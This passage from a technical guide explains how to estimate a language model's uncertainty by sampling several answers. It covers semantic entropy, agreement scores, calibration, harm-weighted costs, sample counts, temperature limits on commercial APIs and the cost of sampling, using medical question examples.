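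The gap works less well on open questions. Clusters of 6, 3 and 1 samples have a gap of 0.3, and so does a cluster of 4 with six single samples, even though most samples in the second case contradict the answer that the system would show. Entropy separates the two cases, at 0.90 and 1.75 nats. Entropy is the better choice for checking whether the model has any settled answer, for example before deciding to search a trusted source.

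The choice of score doesn't matter when the samples form at most two clusters, as on a yes-or-no question. All four scores then rank questions identically, because the majority share determines the other three. With only ten samples, moving one sample to another cluster was enough to produce each difference in the table, so a system should give little weight to a difference like 0.51 against 0.53.

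### Scoring the question or the answer

*Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty, which belongs to a question, from confidence, which belongs to one answer. Entropy, the gap and the pairwise rate measure uncertainty, because they describe how much the samples differ, regardless of which one the user will see.

*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), a study of models that turn questions into database queries, proves that reordering the samples cannot change the entropy, because entropy depends only on the cluster sizes. If five samples split four to one, the entropy is the same whether the system shows an answer from the cluster of four or the one that disagrees with them.

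A match count does depend on the answer shown. If $a$ is that answer and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ are the samples to compare it with, the score is

$$A(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[y_j \text{ matches } a]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The database study includes the displayed answer among the samples, so a four-to-one split gives 0.8 or 0.2. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) instead draws three extra answers and leaves the displayed one out, so a lone answer scores zero. Either convention works, provided that the developer uses the same one when setting the threshold.

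If the system always displays the majority answer and counts it among the samples, the match count is just the majority share. The two can differ when the system generates the displayed answer separately. For instance, *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* measured disagreement with 15 samples per question from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 1.0, but took the answer itself from another run at 0.1. If such a run produced G12D while the ten samples split 7, 2 and 1, the entropy would still be 0.80, but only two of the ten would match the displayed answer.

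The database study found that the distinction made little difference in practice, whereas Lin and colleagues found that scores tied to a particular answer predicted its correctness better. These results are compatible because Lin and colleagues scored all 20 responses to each question, including every minority answer, while a real system usually shows an answer that most samples support. Once the samples exist, counting matches takes almost no extra computation, so a system that generates its answer separately may as well compute the match count alongside the entropy.

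### Deriving semantic entropy

The entropy of 0.80 nats came from counting samples in clusters. Farquhar and colleagues' full definition starts from the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. For a question $x$ and an answer $s$ made of tokens $s_1, \dots, s_N$, the probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it:

$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

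Using the entropy of these probabilities over all possible answers as the score can overstate uncertainty, because it counts each wording as a separate outcome. Suppose one model is certain that sotorasib targets G12C but is equally likely to express this in any of four ways. Its entropy over wordings is $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats. A second model writes "KRAS G12C" half the time and "KRAS G12D" the other half, so its entropy is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. The certain model therefore has twice the entropy of the one that is guessing.

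The reason is that entropy over wordings is the sum of two quantities:

$$H(\text{wording}) = H(\text{meaning}) + H(\text{wording} \mid \text{meaning})$$

The last term measures how much the phrasing varies once the meaning is fixed, which gives no information about error. It accounts for all 1.39 nats of the certain model's entropy. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a trivia question about which construction sector includes refineries and power plants. Every sample shown gave the same answer, the industrial sector, in different wording. Entropy over wordings flagged the answer as a likely confabulation, while semantic entropy did not.

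To remove the phrasing term, the method adds up the probabilities of all the answers in a meaning cluster $c$ and takes the entropy over clusters:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x)$$

Nobody can list every sentence a model might write, so in practice the sums cover only the sampled answers, and this requires two adjustments.

One is for length. Multiplying more probabilities gives a smaller product, so long answers look unlikely even when the model is sure of each word. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.73 and a twelve-token answer 0.28. Farquhar and colleagues therefore average the tokens' log-probabilities instead of adding them:

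$$\tilde{P}(s \mid x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)\right)$$

Both answers then score 0.9. They acknowledge that this step has some empirical success but little theoretical justification.

The averaged values are no longer true probabilities, and their total can exceed one. The other adjustment divides each cluster's total by the total for all the clusters found. If $\tilde{P}(C_i \mid x)$ is the sum of the averaged values in cluster $C_i$, the estimator is

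$$\hat{P}(C_i \mid x) = \frac{\tilde{P}(C_i \mid x)}{\sum_j \tilde{P}(C_j \mid x)}, \qquad SE(x) \approx -\sum_i \hat{P}(C_i \mid x)\,\log \hat{P}(C_i \mid x)$$

Suppose three samples are "KRAS G12C" with an averaged value of 0.8, "the G12C mutant of KRAS" with 0.6, and "KRAS G12D" with 0.6. The first two mean the same thing, so they form one cluster with a total of 1.4, and the G12D cluster has 0.6. Dividing each total by their sum, 2.0, gives 0.7 and 0.3, and the semantic entropy is 0.61 nats.

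Discrete semantic entropy ignores token probabilities and sets $\hat{P}(C_i \mid x)$ to the share of samples in cluster $C_i$. The same three samples then give shares of 2/3 and 1/3 and an entropy of 0.64. This estimate is valid because the model produces likely meanings more often, so as the number of samples grows, the shares approach the probabilities of the meanings under the sampling settings in use. It is also the only version developers can use if their provider returns only text.

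Very little seems to be lost. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly, and *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health* found the same on medical examination questions. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports results for two large models of the time on five question sets, and the two versions' AUROCs never differed by more than 0.01.

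### Giving credit for partial similarity

All these scores treat two answers as either the same or different, so "KRAS G12C" counts as equally different from "the KRAS protein" and from "KRAS G12D". Nikitin and colleagues criticize semantic entropy for the same reason, noting that it separates "apple" from "granny smith" as sharply as from "house".

Graph scores replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number. Each sample becomes a point, and a link between samples $i$ and $j$ has a weight $w_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 for how similar they are. Lin and colleagues take this weight from an entailment model, averaging its probabilities for the two directions. With $m$ samples, their degree score is the average distance between samples:

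$$U_{\text{Deg}} = 1 - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}$$

When the weights are only 0 and 1, this score is the pairwise disagreement rate, except that it also compares each sample with itself. That lowers the result for the 7, 2, 1 split from 0.51 to 0.46. Averaging the weights of a single sample's links gives a confidence for that sample, which is like counting its matches, with partial matches counted as fractions.

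Another of their scores estimates how many distinct meanings the samples contain. It uses the normalised Laplacian, a matrix built from the link weights:

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}, \qquad U_{\text{EigV}} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max(0,\, 1-\lambda_k)$$

Here $W$ holds the weights, $I$ is the identity matrix, $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each sample's total weight, and the $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of $L$. If every weight is 1 within a group and 0 between groups, $L$ has one zero eigenvalue for each group, so the score is the number of groups, which is three for the 7, 2, 1 split. With intermediate weights, the score can be a fraction. For two samples with similarity $w$, the formula reduces to $1 + (1-w)/(1+w)$, so identical answers count as one meaning, unrelated answers as two, and answers with a similarity of 0.5 as about 1.33. *Position* (2026) describes scores of this kind as implicit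 clustering, because they measure how far the answers fall into groups.

A third score from Lin and colleagues, eccentricity, assigns each sample coordinates using the matrix's eigenvectors and measures how far the samples lie from their common centre. The three scores performed about equally well. The choice of similarity measure mattered more, and entailment worked best. In one of their examples, the question was why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating. The ten samples included "There's no cure", "a large flock of birds" and "because it happened just as farming season began". These answers do not contradict each other, so a score based on the absence of contradiction showed low uncertainty. The score based on entailment showed high uncertainty because hardly any of the answers supported another.

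Kernel language entropy, from Nikitin and colleagues, combines partial similarity with entropy. It puts the similarities into a matrix $K$, called a kernel, scaled so that its diagonal entries add up to one, and applies the entropy formula to the eigenvalues:

$$KLE(x) = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

For two samples with a kernel similarity of 0.5, where 1 means identical, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25 and the entropy is 0.56 nats. The entropy would be 0 for identical answers and 0.69 for unrelated ones. Nikitin and colleagues prove that semantic entropy is a special case of this measure, in which samples in the same cluster count as identical and samples in different clusters count as unrelated. The 7, 2, 1 split then gives eigenvalues of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is again 0.80 nats.

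Their best version computes the kernel from a graph, using a calculation that resembles heat flow. Heat placed on one answer spreads along the links for a time $t$, and the kernel $K_t = e^{-tL}$ gives the amount that reaches each of the others. Here $L$ is the plain Laplacian $D - W$. The weight of a link is the sum of two scores, one for each direction of the pair, with 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. "KRAS G12C" and its paraphrase therefore have a link weight of 2, "KRAS G12C" and "the KRAS protein" have 1.5, and G12C and G12D have no link.

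Nikitin and colleagues tested the method on 12 models, all now obsolete, and it usually beat semantic entropy. With Llama 2 70B, it raised AUROC from 0.74 to 0.87 on biomedical questions and from 0.77 to 0.84 on trivia. With Falcon 40B, it did slightly worse than semantic entropy on one set of search questions. Graph and kernel scores are still in use, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) compares several of them.

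Partial credit can understate serious disagreements in medicine. Only one of the two earlier ibuprofen answers warns about stomach ulcers. If entailment holds in one direction and the other check is neutral, the pair gets a link of 1.5, the same as "KRAS G12C" and "the KRAS protein", so the score treats the missing warning as harmless vagueness. A system that relies on warnings should either use strict clusters or set the similarity of such pairs by its own rules.

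### A ranking is not a probability

A majority share of 0.7 means that the model gave the same answer in seven of ten samples, not that the answer has a 70% chance of being right. In *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026) drew ten samples per question from open-weight models. On questions about long patient records, average self-agreement was 0.94 when the answer was right and 0.77 when it was wrong. On decisions about emergency patients, the figures were 0.83 and 0.79. Treating self-agreement as a probability would therefore have given wrong answers, on average, a 77% chance of being right in the first task and 79% in the second.

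A score can rank answers well but be poorly calibrated, or be well calibrated but rank answers poorly. If it gives 0.98 to every right answer and 0.97 to every wrong one, it ranks them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but answers scored 0.97 are never right. If a model is right 80% of the time and every answer gets a score of 0.8, the score is calibrated, meaning that answers scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time. However, its AUROC is 0.5, and it cannot help a system decide which answers to withhold.

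*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) recommends checking confidence signals, including agreement among samples, against observed correctness with one of two measures. Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences, giving more weight to fuller bins. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence $c_i$ and outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

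$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A confidence of 0.7 gives a score of 0.09 if the answer is right and 0.49 if it is wrong, and a confidence of 0.5 on every question gives exactly 0.25.

Lyu and colleagues used the Brier score to compare the majority share, the gap and entropy on nine sets of reasoning problems, including mathematics, planning and family relationships. They drew 40 samples per question from eleven models at a temperature of 0.4 and took the majority answer as final. The best alternative they tested for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was the model's stated confidence. For Codex it was the model's judgement of whether its answer was true, and for Llama it was the model's token probabilities.

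| Model | Majority share | Gap | Entropy-based | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.159 | 0.175 | 0.179 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.207 | 0.205 | 0.271 |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.116 | 0.154 |
| Llama 70B | 0.154 | 0.165 | 0.182 | 0.252 |

All three measures beat the alternatives, usually by more than they differed from one another. The majority share was best for Codex and most open models, while the gap and entropy were slightly better for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Lyu and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training stage in which people's preferences shape a model's answers, causes this difference, and they recommend the gap or entropy for models trained this way. The evidence for this is weak, because they tested it directly on only one pair of small Olmo models, whose Brier scores of 0.239 to 0.268 were about what a constant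 confidence of 0.5 would achieve.

Their entropy measure also differs from semantic entropy. They divide by the logarithm of the number of distinct answers found, then subtract the result from one:

$$1 - \frac{H}{\ln K}$$

where $K$ is the number of clusters. The 7, 2, 1 split scores 0.27 and the 7, 1, 1, 1 split 0.32, so the second now looks more consistent, which reverses the order that plain entropy gives. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of samples, as Cherif does, keeps the original order. A developer who reads that "entropy" worked well in a study therefore needs to check which version the researchers used.

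Rescaling a score to run from 0 to 1 does not make it a probability. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) turns entropy into confidence with an exponential function. The simplest such function, $e^{-H}$, would turn 0.80 nats into 0.45, but that figure need not match how often such answers are right.

A calibration set can link the majority share to the chance that an answer is correct. If 90 of the 100 calibration answers with a majority share near 0.7 were right, the system can report 90% for similar questions. Lin and colleagues found that this kind of simple calibration made their scores match the actual chance of a correct answer. The conversion may not carry over to a different mix of questions, since *Different Questions, Different Models* (2025) found that the reliability of uncertainty scores varied with the clinical specialty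 and the type of question. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes training the model so that agreement tracks correctness, but this doesn't help a developer who only rents access to someone else's model.

A system that only withholds answers scoring above a threshold needs scores that rank answers well, but they don't have to be probabilities. Before switching the system on, its developer should still check on a calibration set that wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones. Cherif found a slight tendency in the opposite direction when testing semantic entropy on four very small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Cherif attributes this to the models converging on common misconceptions when wrong and framing correct answers in varied ways. The test had only 50 questions in each of three fields.

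### Weighing a disagreement by its consequences

Entropy does not reflect how much a disagreement matters. Suppose seven samples recommend "amoxicillin" and three "amoxycillin", an older British spelling, and the software fails to merge them. On another question, seven samples give a dose of 50 mg and three give 5 mg. The entropy is 0.61 nats in both cases. Better clustering would merge the two spellings, but a seven-to-three split over a tenfold difference in dose would still score the same as one over whether to take a tablet in the morning or the evening.

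The stakes of real medical disagreements vary widely. *Auditing Institutional Heterogeneity for Generative AI in Patient Education* (2026) compared patient handbooks from 102 American transplant centres and used a language model to rate the stakes wherever their advice differed. The model rated 95% of the disagreements about the timing of pregnancy and mycophenolate, a drug that suppresses the immune system, as highly significant, compared with between 15% and 25% of those about limits on lifting weights. According to the paper, clinicians would have to review these ratings before anyone used them in patient care.

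A system can include the stakes by giving each kind of mistake a cost. If $\ell(a,k)$ is the cost of showing answer $a$ when the answer in cluster $k$ is right, the expected cost of showing $a$ is

$$R(a) = \sum_k p_k\, \ell(a,k)$$

This calculation treats the shares as probabilities, which has all the problems just described. If every mismatch carries a penalty of 1, the expected penalty for showing the majority answer is one minus the majority share, or 0.3 for the 7, 2, 1 split. The expected penalty for showing a randomly chosen sample is the degree score, 0.46. Both scores therefore assume that all mistakes are equally bad.

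*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice from AI systems, weights mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24. Suppose seven sampled answers give morning as the time to take a tablet, two give evening and one gives noon. If any mix-up is mild, the expected harm of showing the morning answer is 0.3 × 1, or 0.3. For a question about dose, suppose seven answers give 50 mg, two give 5 mg and one gives 40 mg. If showing 50 mg would be a severe error when 5 mg is right and a mild one when 40 mg is right, the expected harm is 0.2 × 24 + 0.1 × 1, or 4.9. That is about sixteen times as high as for the first question, although any score based on cluster sizes is the same for both. The weights are somewhat arbitrary, since they were chosen to keep the benchmark's ranking of systems stable.

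Besides refining the warning, the same formula can change which answer a system should show. Suppose six of ten sampled answers are that a patient can take ibuprofen, and four are that an ulcer rules it out. If taking the drug wrongly is given a harm of 24 and avoiding it needlessly a harm of 1, the majority answer has an expected harm of 9.6 (0.4 × 24), while advice to avoid the drug has an expected harm of 0.6 (0.6 × 1). The formula therefore favors the minority answer.

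Wang and Holmes (2024) provide the theory behind this approach in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*. They choose a measure of how good an answer is compared with a hypothetical true one, and derive the uncertainty from it. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) tested such a score against semantic entropy and kernel language entropy on five types of output. It was the best predictor of answer quality on four and competitive on the fifth, plain classification. Some of that advantage is expected, because the score and the measure of answer quality were both specific to each task.

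These distances measure how answers differ, but clinicians would have to judge how much harm a difference could cause. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), radiologists who did not know how the models had performed rated how much harm each wrong option could cause if a clinician acted on it. A coarser scheme may be enough for free-text answers. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) used three categories to settle differences between human annotators of cancer records: equivalent answers, disagreements that would not alter a clinical decision, and disagreements that would lead to different management. A hospital could have a judge model sort pairs of sampled answers into these categories, then merge the equivalent answers and give most of the weight to disagreements that would change treatment.

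## How many samples to draw and what to vary between them

The second premise of the argument for withholding is that a few samples reveal how far a model's answers spread. If the model gives meaning $k$ with probability $p_k$, and the samples are independent, all $n$ of them agree with probability

$$P(\text{unanimous}) = \sum_k p_k^{\,n}$$

The table applies this to a model that wavers between two answers.

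| Probability of the usual answer | 3 samples agree | 5 agree | 10 agree | 20 agree | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 28% | 9% | 0.6% | under 0.1% | 7 |
| 0.80 | 52% | 33% | 11% | 1% | 14 |
| 0.95 | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 59 |

Agreement among a few samples is therefore weak evidence that the model's answer is stable. If five samples all match, the model could still give a different answer up to 45% of the time, at the 95% confidence level. With ten matching samples, the limit is 26%.

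Checking whether five samples agree catches occasional mistakes well, but it becomes less reliable the more often the model makes the same mistake. Suppose a system shows its first sample only if the next four agree with it. If the first sample is a wrong answer that the model gives one time in twenty, the chance that the other four repeat it is about six in a million, so five samples are enough. When the model's usual answer is wrong, the error is much more likely to pass. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.6 appears in all five samples 8% of the time, one with a probability of 0.8 does so 33% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.95 does so 77% of the time.

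In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) tested three open-weight models on four question sets. Going from two samples to five raised the AUROC of discrete semantic entropy in all 12 combinations, by 0.05 to 0.12. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) sampled answers after each step of a model's reasoning and found little benefit beyond three samples per step. The accuracy gap between problems on which the entropy fell steadily and the rest was 22.5 percentage points with three samples per step, 21.9 with five and 21.2 with ten. But each problem had several steps, so even the smallest setting used more than three samples per problem.

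### Why small samples understate entropy

Entropy estimated from a small sample is too low on average. The model with an 80/20 split has a true entropy of 0.50 nats, but the average estimate is 0.44 from ten samples and 0.38 from five, partly because a unanimous sample gives an estimate of zero. The shortfall is larger when a question has many possible answers, since a small sample misses most of them. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) had GPT-4o write programs for 175 competition problems and grouped equivalent programs. Measured entropy rose from 1.22 with five programs per problem to 2.23 with 30, and grew much more slowly after that.

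Statisticians have published several corrections. Miller's, from 1955, adds a term that depends on the number of clusters found, $M$. *Complexity in animal communication* (2013) gives it as

$$H \approx \hat{H} + \frac{M-1}{2n}$$

For clusters of 7, 2 and 1 samples, this correction raises the entropy estimate from 0.80 to 0.90 nats. When data are sparse, the corrected estimate can still be well below the true entropy. *Orthographic depth at two scales, with English also matched for lexicon size* (2026), a study of spelling, built an artificial vocabulary with a true entropy of 1 bit, in which each of 20,000 units appeared only twice. The uncorrected estimate was 0.50 bits, and the correction raised it only to 0.68.

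Chao and Shen's correction (2003) comes from ecology, where researchers want to know how many species a survey has missed. If many answers have turned up only once, there are probably others that have not turned up at all. With $f_1$ as the number of clusters that contain a single sample, the estimated coverage is $\hat{C} = 1 - f_1/n$, and the corrected entropy is

$$\hat{H}_{CS} = -\sum_k \frac{\hat{C}p_k \ln(\hat{C}p_k)}{1-(1-\hat{C}p_k)^n}$$

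The denominator is the probability that an answer this common appears at least once in $n$ samples, so dividing by it gives more weight to rare answers. The correction raises the entropy estimate from 0.80 to 1.00 nats for the 7, 2, 1 split and from 0.94 to 1.43 nats for the 7, 1, 1, 1 split. *Measuring Grammatical Diversity from Small Corpora* (2024) reviews such corrections and reports that this one did best in comparisons where the number of alternatives was unknown.

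McCabe and colleagues improved Chao and Shen's entropy estimator for language models by combining its coverage estimate with Lin and colleagues' eigenvalue count of meanings. They treated the entropy from 100 samples as the true value and measured the squared error of estimates from ten samples. On biomedical questions, the average error for each of five models ranged from 1.64 to 2.04 with plain discrete entropy, 0.96 to 1.31 with Chao and Shen's estimator, and 0.69 to 0.83 with their own.

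A more accurate entropy estimate does not always detect wrong answers better. If every question gets ten samples, a bias that lowers all the scores by a similar amount barely changes their ranking. The bias matters more when the number of samples varies between questions. McCabe and colleagues' corrected entropy detected wrong answers better than plain entropy, but estimating the number of distinct meanings worked better still. They also point out that clustering software can raise entropy by splitting answers that agree. Ten matching samples still score zero under both Miller's correction and Chao and Shen's, so neither correction can detect instability that the samples don't show.

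### Choosing a temperature, where the provider allows it

Temperature changes how often samples disagree, even when the model and the question stay the same. Suppose a model at temperature 1 names the wrong target mutation for sotorasib with probability 0.05 and the right one with probability 0.95. Five samples will include both answers 23% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the probability of the wrong answer falls to 0.003, and five samples include both answers only 1.4% of the time. At temperature 1.5, that probability rises to 0.12, and five samples include both answers 48% of the time.

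This example leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) notes that every token becomes equally likely as the temperature rises without limit. Samples start to differ because of stray words at much lower temperatures, as they did at 1.5 in tests by Kuhn and colleagues.

Some randomness in sampling can help separate right answers from wrong ones. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) measured the average entropy of the token probabilities in models' solutions. On easy and medium problems, entropy rose much faster with temperature in wrong solutions than in right ones. On hard problems, right solutions did not reliably have low entropy.

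The exact temperature between 0.5 and 1 may not matter much. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) used repeated sampling to find inconsistencies in documents, and two models performed about as well at 0.5 as at 1.0. For majority voting, *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) found that the best temperature is often near 1.0 with many samples and lower with few. But voting is meant to average out the disagreement that a warning system measures, so a developer should choose the temperature using a calibration set rather than copy it from a voting study.

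With many commercial models, developers no longer have this choice:

- **Anthropic.** Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page says that temperature must be 1.0 or unset.
- **Google.** Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page says that the model ignores custom temperatures. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* had earlier recommended keeping the default of 1.0.
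- **OpenAI.** Some GPT-5 models reject any temperature except 1, according to an error message quoted in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. A software developer, henry-fung, in *feat(openai/azure): enable temperature when reasoning_effort=none*, reports that GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 accept other values only with reasoning switched off.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can still set the temperature freely. For everyone else, the restriction matters little, because most research on semantic entropy samples at 1.0 anyway. It does rule out one common design, which generates the displayed answer at a temperature of 0.1 and the samples for checking at 1.0. On Gemini 3.6 Flash, such a system would run without an error but draw both from the same distribution. It is simpler to show an answer from the largest cluster.

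### Models that reason before they answer

Most of these restrictions apply to reasoning models, which write out hidden working before they answer. If $r$ stands for one version of the working, the probability of answer $a$ to question $x$ is an average over all the versions the model might write:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

Once the model's reasoning has concluded that the target is G12D, the model will almost certainly answer G12D. The token probabilities of the final answer can then be close to 1 even though another run would have reached G12C. The uncertainty lies in which reasoning the model generates, $P(r \mid x)$, so each sample has to repeat the reasoning from the beginning. Five answers drawn from the same reasoning would almost certainly agree, even if that reasoning were wrong.

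Reasoning can increase or reduce the spread of answers. It can reduce the spread by correcting random slips, which removes harmless disagreement, or by leading every run to the same mistaken conclusion. A threshold set with reasoning off should therefore not carry over to the same model with reasoning on. Training may also reduce variety. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) warns that models trained to follow instructions may give answers that vary little in meaning even when the models are uncertain.

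### What to vary between samples

The simplest approach is to send the same prompt repeatedly and change only the random seed. This shows only how much the answers vary for that exact prompt. Software can sample a token by dividing each candidate's logit by the temperature, adding a different random number to each, and picking the highest total. *Waste Not, Want Not* (2025) reused those random numbers from one response to another, which made the responses more alike at every temperature above zero, by about as much as roughly halving the temperature would have. A developer who fixes one seed to make results reproducible may therefore hide disagreement between samples. It is better to give each sample its own seed and record it, although even a fixed seed does not guarantee identical output, according to Google Cloud's *adjust parameter values* page.

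**The wording.** Rewording the question exposes answers that depend on how the user happened to ask. Suppose a system asks about a drug interaction in four ways and draws three samples for each. "Can I take these together?" and one other wording get three yeses each, while "Is it dangerous to take these together?" and the fourth get three answers that advise against it. Repeating any one wording would have shown perfect agreement. The total entropy splits into two parts:

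$$H(\text{answer}) = H(\text{answer} \mid \text{wording}) + I(\text{answer};\text{wording})$$

The first part is the average entropy of the answers within each wording, which is zero in this example. The second part, mutual information, measures how much the answer depends on the wording and accounts for all 0.69 nats.

Kelly and colleagues changed the prompt and the random draw together when they tested recent models, so their results don't isolate the effect of rewording. Drawing several samples per wording, as in the drug example, would separate the two effects. Rewording can also cause false alarms, because a paraphrase that drops the patient's age or a "not" changes the question.

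For multiple-choice questions, rotating the options between samples can reveal answers that depend on position. Suppose a model doesn't know the answer to a question with four options and always picks the first. Repeated samples with the options in the same order will all agree, but if the system rotates the options so that each comes first once, the model will give four different answers. The software must convert the letters back to the options' text before comparing answers, or it will count four choices of "A" as agreement.

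Many systems search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt, which can greatly change how much the sampled answers vary. In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han et al., 2024), Llama 2 7B answered trivia questions with and without a passage that contained the answer. With the passage, accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. An outdated document could presumably make the samples agree just as closely on a wrong answer. Leaving out one document at a time, or searching again with a different query, shows whether the answer depends on a single source. If the answer changes, the system should check which document is current before attributing the change to the model.

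A developer can therefore choose what to vary according to the likely fault. For a public service, where people describe the same problem in many ways, sampling five wordings once each will probably reveal more than sampling one wording five times. Developers of a hospital system that sends a fixed template have less reason to reword it and more reason to vary the documents.

### What the samples and comparisons cost

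Researchers typically draw 5 or 10 samples, according to *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026). Each sample requires a full model call, and comparing $k$ samples can take up to $k(k-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons. The clustering procedure that checks one member of each cluster reaches this maximum only when all the answers differ.

| Samples | Comparisons if all agree | Comparisons if all differ |
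|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 9 | 45 |
| 20 | 19 | 190 |

Each comparison involves up to two entailment checks, one per direction. A small entailment model can do these with little compute, but if a language model is the judge, ten answers that all differ could take 90 more calls.

Hidden reasoning makes sampling much more expensive. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, and users cannot turn the reasoning off. Suppose a question has 500 tokens, the reasoning 1,500 and the answer 50. One sample would cost 6.6 cents, and ten would cost 66 cents. Without the reasoning, ten samples would cost 6 cents.

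Long prompts are less of a problem, because the provider can store a prompt and reuse it. A 20,000-token patient record costs 16 cents to send at the normal rate but 0.4 cents to read from Anthropic's cache. Caching works only if the beginning of the prompt stays the same, so a system that rewords the question should put the question after the record.

### Stopping early

If the rule is to show an answer only when all five samples agree, the system can stop at the first disagreement. For the sotorasib question, where the two answers have probabilities of 0.64 and 0.36, this takes three samples on average instead of five and never changes the decision. But it saves little overall, because questions on which the model is consistent still need all five. If the model is consistent on 80% of questions and the rest resemble the sotorasib question, the average is 4.6 samples. Drawing samples one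 at a time also takes longer than drawing them all at once.

Bayesian estimation can save samples on the consistent questions too. Instead of treating the observed shares as the true probabilities, Ciosek and colleagues calculate how plausible each possible distribution over meanings is, given the samples so far, and average the entropy over all of them. In the basic version, with $K$ possible meanings and cluster sizes $n_j$, the average is

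$$\mathbb{E}[H] = \psi(1+K\alpha+n) - \sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha+n_j}{K\alpha+n}\,\psi(\alpha+n_j+1)$$

where $\psi$ is a standard function called the digamma function and $\alpha$ sets the starting assumption. With two possible meanings and $\alpha = 1$, which treats every split between them as equally plausible at the start, two matching samples give an entropy of 0.46 nats, five give 0.35 and ten give 0.25. Plain entropy is zero in all three cases. The Bayesian score therefore reflects how little two matching samples prove.

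The full version also learns from 200 training questions how many meanings to expect, and it uses the probability that the model assigned to each sampled text. These probabilities make even a single sample informative. If the model wrote "KRAS G12C" with probability 0.97, that meaning must have a probability of at least 0.97, so the entropy has to be low.

The improvement was largest with the fewest samples. With two samples, the Bayesian score's AUROC was 0.04 to 0.11 higher than that of discrete semantic entropy across the 12 combinations, but with five it was at most 0.03 higher. With two samples from Mistral Small, the largest model, the Bayesian score did worse on one question set than asking the model whether its answer was true, and worse on another than using the probability of a single answer.

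Ciosek and colleagues also used the method to decide when to stop sampling. The system draws samples until the variance of its entropy estimate falls below a chosen level, so hard questions get more samples than easy ones. This version needed 59% as many samples as Farquhar and colleagues' method to reach the same AUROC. Ciosek and colleagues say that using text probabilities was key to their good results, so a developer whose provider returns only text should expect a smaller reduction in samples.

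### Predicting the score from one pass

Semantic entropy probes don't need repeated sampling once trained. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. Kossen and colleagues drew ten samples for each training question, calculated their semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. They then trained a simple linear classifier, the probe, to predict that label from the hidden states of a single answer. Training required 1,000 to 2,000 examples but no answer key.

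In tests on short answers, the probes distinguished high from low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. They worked almost as well on the hidden state just before the first word of the answer, so a system could decline a question before generating anything. One very high result needs caution because it came from a biomedical question set with many yes-or-no questions. These tend to have low entropy, so the probe could do well just by recognising them.

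Predicting wrong answers is harder. The probes beat similar probes trained directly on correctness by between 0.02 and 0.11 in AUROC on kinds of question that were not in the training data. They avoided the ten extra generations that sampling required, but detected errors less well than sampling did. Kossen and colleagues show the size of that gap only in charts, and the models they tested are now old.

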